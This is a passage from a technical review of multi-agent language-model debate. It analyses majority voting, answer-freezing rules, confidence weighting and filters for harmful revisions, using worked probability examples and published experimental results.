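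The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu dropped a program once any judge's response became unreadable, which happened mostly on disputed programs. At the first debate round, the judges had split four to three on 31.1% of the dropped programs, against 3.7% of those that remained. Shu followed a fixed set because comparing all 600 programs before discussion with only those that remained afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. The pattern held without the judge responsible for most of the unreadable responses.

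In the blind round, a narrow vote was a warning that the verdict might be wrong. The majority was right on 65.3% of the programs that split the judges four to three and on 85.5% of the others. That warning was gone by the third round, when every wrong verdict in the fixed set was unanimous. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Before discussion, this corrected the group's verdict in 8 of 2,037 replacements, all on two programs. After one round of discussion, it changed no verdicts. One vote can only overturn a four-to-three split, so an outside check of this kind has to come before the agents confer.

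### Where discussion does beat a vote

*When Debate Helps* tested two models under the same procedure and found no gain over the initial vote for Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain for the newer Qwen3-4B. In a larger comparison, ordinary debate among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% over eight tests, while a vote among 20 independent answers averaged 71.6%. The 20-answer vote is a harder baseline to beat than the debaters' own initial vote because it used roughly as much computation as the debate.

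Most of this average gain comes from one test of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Over the other seven tests, the gain averages 0.8 points, with debate ahead on four, behind on two and level on one. The result is evidence that discussion sometimes helps, but it does not show a large benefit across subjects.

*When Debate Helps* links the gains to *recoverable headroom*, the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the correct answer but the initial vote is wrong. A debate can improve on the vote by rescuing such an answer or by finding one that nobody had at the start. It loses ground when it overturns a vote that was right. If $H$ is the headroom, $M$ the share of questions on which no agent starts with the correct answer, and $V$ the share on which the initial vote is right, the gain is exactly

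$$\text{gain} = H r + M s - V \ell,$$

where $r$ is the rate of rescue, $s$ the rate of finding a new correct answer and $\ell$ the rate of loss.

Suppose a group's initial vote is right on 70 of 100 questions. On another 15, at least one agent has the correct answer but is outvoted, and on the last 15 no agent has it. If debate recovers 5 of the outvoted answers, finds 1 that no agent had, and loses 4 that the vote had right, the group ends with 72 correct. If it loses 7 instead, the group ends with 69, below its initial vote. In the experiments, groups with more headroom at the start, meaning more outvoted correct answers, gained more from debate. Part of that relationship is built in, because a group with no headroom has no outvoted answers to recover. Having a correct answer at the start is also not enough, since agents still have to recognise it without giving up too many correct majorities.

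Differences between models can increase headroom by widening the range of first answers. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this with logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. Agents assigned a role to every character, discussed the characters one at a time and could revise a role after each discussion, so the researchers could see corrections that a final score would not show. They varied six features of the debate, including team size, the mix of models, the order of discussion and whether agents could see one another's confidence.

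The strength of the models and the diversity of the team mattered most. Changing the order or showing confidence helped little. Majority pressure suppressed independent corrections, but effective teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus. Revisions that followed valid reasoning were the best predictor of improvement. These puzzles are a favourable case because an agent can test a proposed role against the other statements, a kind of check that factual questions often don't allow.

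### What moves an agent

Counting revisions can show an average drift, and comparing agents' errors can show how much independence they have lost, but neither explains why a particular agent changed its answer. An isolated control group shows how often agents change their answers without peers, on average, but nobody can observe what the same agent would have answered in the same call if its peers had been silent. Answers also vary by chance. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same difficult science questions three times under identical conditions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed.

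The agent's own explanation is not a reliable guide either, because in many cases the written reasoning seems to have followed the decision instead of producing it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. Llama (52.4% in debate, 35.4% alone) and Gemma (48.5% and 12.6%) showed the same pattern.

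To find out what makes a message influential, researchers have to alter it. Batra and colleagues found that identical text had a different effect when they attributed it to the model reading it rather than to another agent. A stated record of past accuracy also influenced all three models more than a professional title did. Hao and colleagues kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied the support given for that answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a peer merely stated it, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that didn't help solve the question, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it far less often and resisted the generic text, but the false argument raised its rate from 20.0% to 37.2%.

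These rates overstate what happens in ordinary discussions, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The false arguments were also longer than the bare answers, so length may explain part of their effect. Still, a specific argument can persuade these models even when it is wrong, which makes it hard to block only the harmful revisions. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well from the first answers which agents would switch to a peer's answer, but not reliably whether the switch would help. When they prompted the 20% of agents most likely to switch, asking them to think independently, harmful revisions in that group fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

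## Freezing the majority answer: what it guarantees and how it performed

Asking agents to think independently suppressed good revisions along with bad ones. Choi and colleagues instead changed the rules about who may revise. In their model, discussion brings no expected gain because right and wrong answers have the same influence, so they tested three rules meant to give right answers an advantage.

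### Three rules about who may revise

Under the *oracle rule*, an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the discussion, and only the others revise. The rule can't be used in practice because applying it requires the answer key. Choi and colleagues included it to see how much a perfect bias towards the truth could achieve.

They say that the rule makes the discussion drift towards the correct answer but do not prove it. The proof is short. Let $A_t$ be the share of agents whose answer is correct at round $t$. No correct answer ever disappears, so $A_{t+1} \geq A_t$ whatever the other agents do, and therefore

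$$E[A_{t+1} \mid A_0, \dots, A_t] \geq A_t.$$

The share of correct answers is a submartingale, so the expected share never falls from one round to the next, and it rises as long as some wrong agent has a chance of switching to the correct answer.

In the earlier example of five agents with weights (3, 2), the oracle rule raises the expected share of correct answers from 0.6 to 0.816 in one round. This gain comes from the answer key, not the discussion. If the agents ignored one another and answered again with the same belief of 0.6, locking the correct answers would raise the share to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Discussion does slightly worse because wrong agents tend to be in groups with few correct answers, and reading their group's answers makes them less likely to switch to the correct one.

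The *conformist rule*, or freezing rule, uses the majority vote instead of the answer key to decide which answers to keep. An agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it, and every other agent revises. Choi and colleagues justify the rule with their theorem that a vote amplifies a small lead. The rule keeps the same answers as the oracle would when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, it keeps the wrong answers and has the agents who were right revise theirs.

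The *follower rule* is looser. In each round, an agent adopts the previous majority answer with probability 30% and otherwise produces a new one, so even a unanimous group can change its answer.

### Why an absolute majority can never lose

Choi and colleagues describe the freezing rule in words and state no theorem about it, but a counting argument shows that if an answer has an absolute majority in the initial vote, it will be the group's final answer. Suppose $k$ of $N$ agents give the same answer and $k > N/2$. All $k$ of them keep it, so in the next round that answer has at least $k$ votes, while any other answer has at most $N-k$, which is less than $k$. The answer therefore keeps its absolute majority, and the same argument applies to every later round.

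This guarantee holds for any model, prompt and number of rounds, because it assumes nothing about how the agents reason. It also prevents the group from ever improving on its initial vote. With two options and an odd number of agents, one option always has an absolute majority, so freezing makes the discussion irrelevant to the outcome. If only the group's answer matters, the system could stop as soon as an absolute majority appears.

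Further rounds can still change the minority's answers, and this may do harm. A group that starts three to two in favour of a wrong answer may end up unanimous. The group's answer is no worse than before, but a user no longer sees the narrow split that could have been a reason to doubt it.

The guarantee does not hold when the leading answer has only a plurality. Suppose five agents answer A, A, B, C and D. The two agents who chose A keep it, but if the other three all settle on B, B wins three to two and is frozen from then on. The switch from A to B improves the result if B is correct and worsens it if A is.

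How often this happens depends on how the agents revise. In Choi and colleagues' model, suppose each agent began with weight 2 on A and 1 on each of the other three answers. After reading those five answers, each agent still gives A a 40% share and the others 20% each. In the next round, the three free agents produce one of these results:

| Next round | Probability |
|---|---|
| A gains an absolute majority | 78.4% |
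| A ties with another answer, two votes each | 14.4% |
| A still leads with two votes to one, one and one | 4.8% |
| Another answer overtakes A | 2.4% |

A plurality is therefore fairly safe in this model. Language models that follow one another's arguments could overturn it much more often.

### The five-agent example under each rule

With two options and weights of (3, 2), all five agents start with a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. If three of them answer correctly at first, those three keep their answer and the other two each have a 0.6 chance of answering correctly in the next round, so the expected number of correct answers rises from 3 to 4.2. If only two answer correctly at first, the three wrong agents keep their answer and the two correct agents each have an even chance of switching, so the expected number falls from 2 to 1.

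The table's figures are for one round of discussion, averaged over all possible first answers. The table also shows the mirror case, in which the agents have weights (2, 3) and a belief of 0.4.

| | Average agent, belief 0.6 | Vote, belief 0.6 | Average agent, belief 0.4 | Vote, belief 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| Open discussion | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
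| Conformist (freezing) | 0.664 | 0.683 | 0.336 | 0.317 |
| Follower | 0.625 | 0.682 | 0.375 | 0.318 |
| Oracle | 0.816 | 0.926 | 0.616 | 0.683 |

At a belief of 0.6, freezing raises the average agent's accuracy to 0.664, because the gain of 0.119 from groups with a correct majority outweighs the loss of 0.055 from groups with a wrong one. A second round raises the average to 0.681. It then levels off at 0.683, the accuracy of the initial vote, once every agent agrees with the majority.

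At a belief of 0.4, the same rule lowers the average agent's accuracy to 0.336. The rule is therefore "non-degrading" for the group's vote, but it can make the agents' own answers less accurate on some questions. Unlike the oracle rule, freezing does not make the share of correct answers a submartingale, because the expected share can fall. When two of the five agents are correct, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. On a benchmark with equal numbers of questions at beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, the gains and losses in average accuracy would cancel exactly.

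Freezing prevents both the small loss that open discussion causes when the group is probably right and the small gain it causes when the group is probably wrong. The follower rule gives almost the same vote accuracy but has no guarantee on any single question. At a belief of 0.6, the follower rule turns a right vote into a wrong one in 6.6% of discussions and a wrong vote into a right one in 6.5%.

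### How the rules scored

Choi and colleagues tested the rules with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same seven benchmarks as before. These are the scores after five rounds in which every agent read all the others:

| | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Average of the other five | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 67.0% | 83.3% | 69.1% | 70.8% |
| Conformist (freezing) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 69.3% | 75.2% |
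| Follower | 90.0% | 91.3% | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| Oracle | 94.0% | 96.7% | 77.9% | 82.9% |
| Initial vote | 99.0% | 94.0% | 69.1% | 76.9% |

(The average for open discussion was 70.5% in the earlier comparison because the paper gives two different scores for formal logic, 47.6% and 50.0%.)

Both practical rules clearly beat open discussion on average, and nearly all of the improvement came from the two mathematical benchmarks, where open discussion had reduced accuracy the most. Neither rule beat the initial vote, which needs no discussion, and this was also true in shorter debates and in debates on a ring. After two rounds of fully connected debate, both rules averaged about 76% accuracy, within a percentage point of the vote.

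The counting argument implies that freezing should never produce a wrong final answer when an absolute majority initially chose the right one. Yet the conformist rule scored ten points below the vote on arithmetic, which accounts for most of the gap between their averages. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains this. Some correct answers may have had only a plurality of the initial votes, but the paper does not report how many.

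The oracle rule also scored lower than the vote on arithmetic, 94% against 99%. This contradicts Choi and colleagues' statement that the oracle always beats the vote by a large margin, though the statement is true of the averages. The oracle never locks a wrong answer, so a wrong majority cannot explain its lower score.

The human-preference benchmark is a cleaner check because it has only two options. Five readable answers always contain an absolute majority, so freezing should reproduce the initial vote exactly. The vote scored 48.7% and the conformist rule 49.7%, a difference of three questions in 300, so the two scores cannot come from the same readable first answers with the rule applied exactly as described. The comparison between freezing and voting is therefore less exact than the counting argument would allow.

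On the same benchmark, the oracle's vote reached only 59.7%. If wrong agents had answered by coin toss in every round, nearly all of them would have found and locked the right answer by the end. Most of them must therefore have kept repeating the same wrong answer. Asking such agents again helps little, even when the software locks in every correct answer.

### Proofs about other kinds of refinement

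There appears to be no published proof that freezing majority positions keeps refinement from making answers worse, beyond what simple counting shows. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that a committee's vote stays the same when the input changes if a majority of its models share a verdict and keep it after the change. That proof assumes the models keep their verdict, whereas freezing forces them to.

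*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee. It proves that under its protocol, Aegean, each answer the system outputs is at least as good as the one before. Aegean does not freeze majorities. In the paper's example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem whose answer is 13. After an exchange between the agents, one of the mistaken agents corrects itself and the majority moves to 13, whereas freezing the first majority would have kept 17.

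Aegean can instead wait until an answer has kept enough support for several rounds in a row before accepting it. This test would be uninformative if combined with freezing, because a frozen absolute majority persists whether or not anyone has found a reason to doubt it.

The proof makes the strong assumption that an agent that reads a set of solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Under this assumption, a single correct answer is enough to correct every agent that reads it. Ruan and colleagues tested this by letting Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger DeepSeek-R1 read each other's work. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Llama improved from 3% to 54.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 70% to 72%.

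Ruan and colleagues take these results as support for the assumption, and the results do show that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one. But Llama had read solutions that were right on 70% of the problems, so under the assumption it should have scored at least 70%. The proof applies to agents that always choose the best solution they see, which Llama did not do.

### Freezing an answer part by part

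Some answers consist of several parts, such as the fields of a form or the roles in a logic puzzle. A system could freeze each part separately, so that an agent keeps the parts where it agrees with the majority and may revise the rest. The counting argument then applies to each part, so if more than half of the agents agree on a part, the vote on it never changes, whether it is right or wrong. The number of correct parts can still fall, but only through changes to parts that had no absolute majority.

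The parts may not fit together, however. Suppose three agents assess whether a bridge is ready to open, which it is only if both its foundations and its steel are sound:

| | Foundations | Steel | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | sound | sound | ready |
| Agent 2 | sound | unsound | not ready |
| Agent 3 | unsound | sound | not ready |
| Majority | sound | sound | not ready |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Freezing makes the contradiction permanent, because each of the majority's answers is held by two agents who can no longer change it. If Agent 2 now accepts that the steel is sound, it cannot change its verdict on the bridge to match, so its own answers become inconsistent too. The guarantee for each part therefore does not extend to the answer as a whole.

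### What a frozen group gives up

Whether freezing helps depends on how often open discussion overturns a correct majority and how often it corrects a wrong one. Open discussion hurt the Qwen2.5-7B agents' accuracy on arithmetic so much that almost any limit on changing answers would have helped. Other groups have more to lose from freezing. For example, Batra and colleagues found a small gain over the initial vote in groups of three. Under freezing, a gain could come only from questions on which all three agents gave different answers, because two matching answers are already an absolute majority.

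The case against freezing is stronger in the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues studied. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time for every model tested, so freezing would have saved few correct answers. Groups that succeeded did so largely by overturning a wrong consensus, which freezing prevents.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical result. It compares two ideal judges, one who sees everything the agents wrote and one who sees only the points on which they agree. The second judge can never have a lower chance of error, because the points of agreement contain no information that the full record lacks. The paper also claims that the second judge does strictly worse whenever the disagreements contain information about the right answer, but this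 is true only if that information would sometimes change the judge's decision. For example, suppose the full record would leave the judge 90% sure of an answer half the time and 70% sure of it the other half. The judge chooses that answer in both cases and errs 20% of the time, with or without seeing the disagreements.

Stopping a debate once everyone agrees has much the same effect as freezing a unanimous group. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that groups using this rule usually stopped within two rounds. When they stopped before the last permitted round, their answers were right between 67.9% and 94.9% of the time, depending on the subject. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stops even earlier, once two different models independently give the same answer, and reports that such answers are right more than 75% of the time. This saves a lot of computation on easy questions, but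 any mistake the two models share is accepted as the answer.

Letting something overrule the majority instead is also risky. Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a language model read the whole debate and could reverse the group's decision. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. To do better than freezing, a system has to identify which majority answers should be overturned or which individual revisions should be allowed.

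### Why harmful revisions are hard to block

*One Axis, No Brake* (Yibo Hu, 2026) argues that no filter can pick out harmful revisions without information about which first answers were right. In one of its examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly says that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switches after three peers all give the opposite answer. To block this revision, a filter would have to identify the first answer as correct.

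The formal version concerns the set $F$ of cases in which an agent changed its answer. A filter computes a score $g(S)$ from signals $S$ that are available without the answer key, such as the model's stated confidence or its internal activity. Hu measures the filter by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful revision a higher score than a randomly chosen revision of the other kind. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The proposition is that

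$$\sup_g \text{AUROC}_{\text{harmful}}(g(S) \mid F) = \text{AUROC}^{*}_{\text{first answer correct}}(S \mid F),$$

where the right-hand side is the best possible AUROC for detecting correct first answers from the same signals. The two sides are equal because a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct. (Hu calls all other revisions beneficial, including those that replace one wrong answer with another.)

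The proposition is almost true by definition, as Hu acknowledges, so its practical value depends on how well a model's correct answers can be distinguished from its wrong ones. He tested this by showing models how many peers had chosen a different answer, but not the peers' arguments. Across six families of open models, the best available signal detected correct answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89, averaging about 0.72. Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.81 on school science questions but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

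Several attempts to build a better filter failed:

- A filter based on stated confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most beneficial ones too.
- A classifier trained on the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46.
- Altering the model's internal activity to make it trust its first answer more or less changed how often it revised. Within the normal range, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

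Hu calls the measured values a ceiling, but the experiments show only that these methods did no better. As Hu notes, the values are lower bounds on what the best possible filter could achieve. The models tested are also well behind the strongest of 2026, whose confidence may better predict whether their answers are right.

An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy. In the sample used to train the classifier on written reasons, 333 revisions were harmful and 119 were not, so blocking every revision would have left more answers correct. The imbalance arose partly because Hu always showed the models peers who disagreed with them. Whether a filter helps in ordinary use depends on what share of revisions are harmful there.

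Freezing is a filter of this kind that uses agreement among peers as its signal. In the five-agent example with a belief of 0.6, it freezes 82% of the correct first answers, but also 52% of the wrong ones. Majority membership therefore predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.65. With a belief of 0.4, the AUROC drops to 0.35, worse than guessing, because wrong answers are then more likely than correct ones to be in the majority.

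### Groups that start out wrong

Hu also let groups of agents revise for three rounds. He compared groups in which most agents began with the right answer and groups in which most began with a wrong one:

| | Consensus correct, mostly right at first | Consensus correct, mostly wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 94–100% | 0–36% |
| TruthfulQA | 71–100% | 0–32% |

Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference, and neither did hiding how confident the peers were. Across runs, groups that mixed different models scored 60–66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71–77% of their best member. When a minority began with the right answer, the others outvoted it in 71–100% of cases, depending on the run, although each run had only about 5 to 21 such questions.

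A group does not need an absolute majority of correct agents to recover. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right, $\mu$ the share of wrong agents that agree on the most popular wrong answer, and $r$ the confidence of wrong agents relative to right ones. In Hu's simplified model, agents adopt the answer with the most confidence-weighted support. The correct answer leads if $p > \mu r (1-p)$, so the tipping point is

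$$p^{*} = \frac{\mu r}{1 + \mu r}.$$

With the measured averages $\mu = 0.61$ and $r = 0.95$, this is about 0.37. The real groups tipped at roughly the same point, but showing or hiding confidence had no effect on them, so Hu treats the model as an illustration.

He then used the model to estimate how good a filter would have to be to keep groups from locking into a wrong consensus when wrong agents outnumber right ones by at least four to one. Without a filter, all of these groups locked in the wrong answer. The share was 98% with an AUROC of 0.64 and 41% with an AUROC of 0.89. It fell to 5% or less only at an AUROC of about 0.96, well above anything he measured.

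Freezing would keep the initial majority answer in every group that starts with an absolute majority. On TruthfulQA, it would have prevented the losses among groups that started mostly right, which reached 29% in the worst run. It would also have prevented recoveries among groups that started with most agents on the same wrong answer. In the best run, 32% of the groups that started mostly wrong reached the correct consensus. Freezing gives up few correct answers where open discussion almost never corrects a wrong majority, but those groups still end up wrong.

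## Other rules meant to make discussion improve answers

Freezing protects an absolute majority whether it is right or wrong. Other rules are meant to detect when the majority is wrong, using information that a count of answers leaves out, such as how confident the agents are, how well they predict one another, or how they behaved during the debate. These rules can let a correct minority win, which freezing cannot, but they can also overturn a correct majority. They help only if the answers they select are right more often than the majority's when the two differ.

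### Weighting answers by confidence

Zhu and colleagues keep the model of Choi and colleagues but have every agent state a confidence along with its answer. An answer then adds its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to the reader's weights instead of adding 1. If an agent with total weight $S$ and belief $p$ reads answers with confidences $w_j$, its new belief is

$$\frac{S\,p + \sum_{j \text{ correct}} w_j}{S + \sum_j w_j}.$$

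Zhu and colleagues state a theorem that belief in the correct answer is a submartingale if correct answers receive more confidence on average than wrong ones. The proof wrongly replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. Suppose an agent with weights (1, 1) reads one answer, equally likely to be correct or wrong. A wrong answer always comes with confidence 0.5, while a correct one comes with confidence 1 half the time and 0.04 the other half, an average of 0.52. The theorem's condition holds, but the agent's expected belief in the correct answer falls from 0.5 to 0.494. The theorem holds under the stronger condition that correct answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

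This condition must hold on each question, which good calibration does not ensure. Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with, say, 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Suppose each agent's confidence in an answer equals the probability that it gives that answer. If five agents have weights (3, 2) on a question, right answers come with confidence 0.6 and wrong ones with 0.4, and expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.630 in one round. If the weights are (2, 3), wrong answers come with the higher confidence, and expected belief falls from 0.4 to 0.370. This confidence is perfectly calibrated if 60% of questions are of the first kind and 40% of the second. Average belief then rises by only about 0.006, and every shared mistake becomes harder to correct.

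Zhu and colleagues first train the model's confidence to match frequencies of this kind. They then reward high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Finally, they reward accuracy and calibration during a debate. At one point the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and gave only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". On hard questions, training for confidence raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B.

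### Starting from more varied answers

Zhu and colleagues also try to improve the opening answers. They sample ten answers to each question and start the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This affects only the first set of answers that the agents read. After that, each answer has the same influence as before, and expected belief stays where the opening answers left it.

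The selection can make the starting point better or worse. Suppose six of the ten sampled answers are A and the others are B, C, D and E. The most varied five include each answer once, so A loses its lead, which makes the starting point worse if A is right. The selection helps if B is right, because B is certain to enter the debate, whereas five answers picked at random would include it only half the time.

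Zhu and colleagues prove that varied first answers help, but they assume that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. That assumption fails in the earlier example of five agents with weights (3, 2). After one round of open discussion, the vote is right 85% of the time if the first answers were unanimous and 65% of the time if they differed.

In the experiments, the selection raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five opening answers was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Making the sampling more random varied the wording, and sometimes the language, but not the answers themselves.

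These are average scores over six benchmarks, with five agents and five rounds:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Open discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied starts | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied starts and confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied starts and training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Varied starts alone make the debate slightly more accurate than the vote. The agents in the rows with confidence also had extra training that the voting agents did not, so the last row is the better comparison. Stating confidence adds about two points for Qwen and one for Llama over agents trained to combine answers without it. Zhu and colleagues trained the agents on questions from four of the six benchmarks, but the confidence rule also beat the initial vote on the other two, by 1.5 to 6.2 points.

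### Rewarding agents that predict the others

An agent that recognises a common mistake may also expect others to make it, while those who make the mistake may expect everyone to agree with them. *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, builds a rule called AceMAD on this idea. In each round, every agent privately states its own probabilities for the answers and predicts the average of the other agents' probabilities. The Brier rule scores the prediction by subtracting its squared errors from 1:

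$$S_i = 1 - \sum_k \left(\hat q_i^{(k)} - \bar Q_{-i}^{(k)}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat q_i$ is agent $i$'s prediction and $\bar Q_{-i}$ is the others' actual average. The system then multiplies the agent's weight by $e^{\eta S_i}$, with $\eta = 2$ in the experiments. The final decision adds up the agents' probabilities for each answer, multiplied by the squares of their weights.

Suppose four agents give the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and a fifth gives it 0.9. The fifth agent correctly predicts that the others average 0.1 and scores 1. Each of the four also predicts 0.1, but the fifth agent raises the average of its peers to 0.3. With two options, the squared errors are $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, so each of the four scores 0.92. If nobody changes their beliefs or predictions, the fifth agent gains influence as follows:

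| Rounds | Fifth agent's squared weight, relative to each of the others | Group's belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 0.54 |

After five rounds, the lone agent outweighs the other four and the group answers correctly. But the score does not depend on which answer is correct. If the four are right and the lone agent is wrong, the weights change in the same way, and the group gives up a correct answer that freezing would have kept.

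The paper proves that the group's belief in the correct answer is a submartingale if the agents with that answer predict their peers better than the other agents do, by at least a fixed margin in every round. The proof also treats the agents' own beliefs as constant and requires a sufficiently small $\eta$. Because the proof assumes that correct agents predict better, experiments have to test whether they do.

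The main tests favoured the method. They used questions that a single agent answered correctly less than 40% of the time, after a manual check that the failures reflected systematic misconceptions. One agent in five was prompted to act as a skeptic and told, "You suspect the majority might be wrong." Another prompt warned all the agents that others might fall for common misconceptions. Such hints are usually correct on questions chosen because most agents fail them.

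With GPT-4o-mini, the initial vote averaged 19.0% over six of these difficult sets, open discussion 28.6%, and AceMAD 43.3% after three rounds. The paper reports an average of 49.9% for AceMAD and a gain of 20.3 points over the best other form of debate, but the six scores it lists average 43.3%, a gain of 13.6 points. Replacing the predictions with the agents' stated confidence reduced the average to 34.0%, so the predictions seem to contribute.

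The prompts may also account for some of the gain. Even if every agent were completely certain, a lone agent would need three rounds to outweigh four others who expected unanimity, but AceMAD already averaged 39.0% after two rounds.

Results with the larger Qwen3-235B varied more by subject. After three rounds, AceMAD scored 91.0% on logic questions, compared with 30.7% for open discussion, but only 27.1% on medical questions, compared with 59.0% for open discussion. On the full versions of two benchmarks, where most questions are not traps of this kind, AceMAD beat open discussion by about four points. For these full versions, the paper does not compare AceMAD with a vote.

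### Training agents to assess one another's reasoning

*Learning from Self-Debate* adds a term to the model for what an agent concludes from examining the arguments. Besides counting answers, the agent adds a *private critique*, a set of extra weights with a fixed total $m$. Let $b$ be the expected part of $m$ that goes to the correct answer. Under the usual condition that the neighbours' average belief equals the agent's own, the drift is

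$$\frac{b - m\,p}{S + m + w\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the agent reads and $w$ is the weight of each. The drift is positive if the critique favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent's present belief does.

For example, an agent with weights (3, 2) reads five answers and adds a critique with total weight 2, and on average 80% of that weight goes to the correct answer. The drift is (1.6 − 1.2)/12, so expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633. If only half the critique's weight goes to the correct answer, expected belief falls to 0.583. Even a good critique has less effect over time, because the agent's total weight grows. If the numerator stays at 0.4, the next two rounds add 0.021 and 0.015.

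The paper trains this ability with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model first produces several solutions to a problem. The training program picks two of them and shows them to the model as a debate, and the model then writes a new solution. In one version, the program picks solutions with the most common and second most common answers. At both stages, the model earns +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The method requires an answer key only during training.

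The control models had the same kind of training without the debate stage. For Qwen3-8B, one round of debate among five control agents lowered the average score on four mathematics tests from 54.2% to 53.6%. After debate training, a round of debate raised the average from 56.7% to 61.6%. For Qwen3-4B, debate raised the average by 0.1 points without debate training and by 3.5 points with it.

These averages give equal weight to MATH500, which has 500 problems, and to three competition sets with 30 or 40 each. When every problem counts equally, debate after training gains about 1.3 points for the 8B model and almost nothing for the 4B model. The corresponding control groups lost 1.2 and 2.9 points, so the training mostly kept debate from lowering scores on MATH500.

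In Qwen3-4B groups, the training reduced harmful revisions from 3.3% to 2.2% of agents' answers, averaged over the four tests, and raised beneficial ones from 5.3% to 9.4%. This is better than the result of the prompts for independent thinking, which reduced both kinds of revision. The skill carried over only weakly to other subjects, with debate adding between 0.2 and 0.5 points on four tests of common sense, human preferences and medicine.

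A critique does harm when a wrong argument is more persuasive than a right one. In one MATH500 problem, the agents had to simplify $(-k+4)+(-2+3k)$, which is $2k+2$. One agent added a question about the coefficient of $k$, which was not part of the problem, and answered 2. More agents adopted that answer as the debate continued. At the start of the debate, wrong responses on MATH500 were on average about three times as long as right ones, and *Learning from Self-Debate* suggests that the long ones dominated what the agents read.

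### Overturning the majority after the discussion

A system can also change how it reaches the final decision without changing the discussion. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. Always siding with the majority gave an overall accuracy of 74.3%, and a perfect rule for choosing between the two sides would have reached 84.3%.

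The rule is a classifier built from decision trees. It estimates the probability that the minority is right and overturns the vote if this exceeds a threshold. It uses 22 features of each debate, including how often agents changed sides, whether the minority brought new arguments, and how much support each side's reasoning received. Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the reasoning without seeing the correct answer.

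Reversing a majority vote adds a right answer if the minority was correct and removes one if the majority was correct, so the rule improves accuracy if more than half its reversals are right. Of the classifier's 48 reversals, 39 were right, a precision of 81.2%, and accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points. In the same experiment, the language model GPT-4o made more correct reversals (70) but was less selective, and its reversals lowered accuracy overall.

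The classifier's overall AUROC was only 0.74, close to the values Hu measured for signals that might identify harmful revisions. A signal this weak can still help if the system acts only in the clearest cases, though here that meant missing 136 of the 175 correct minorities.

The reported gain is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. The 48 reversals are also a small sample, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 68% to 90%.

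The rule wrongly overturned the majority in nine cases. In six of them, the minority had shown the usual signs of being right, such as holding its position or offering seemingly independent arguments. The other three involved ambiguous questions. The rule also cannot help when all three agents make the same mistake, because it acts only on split votes.

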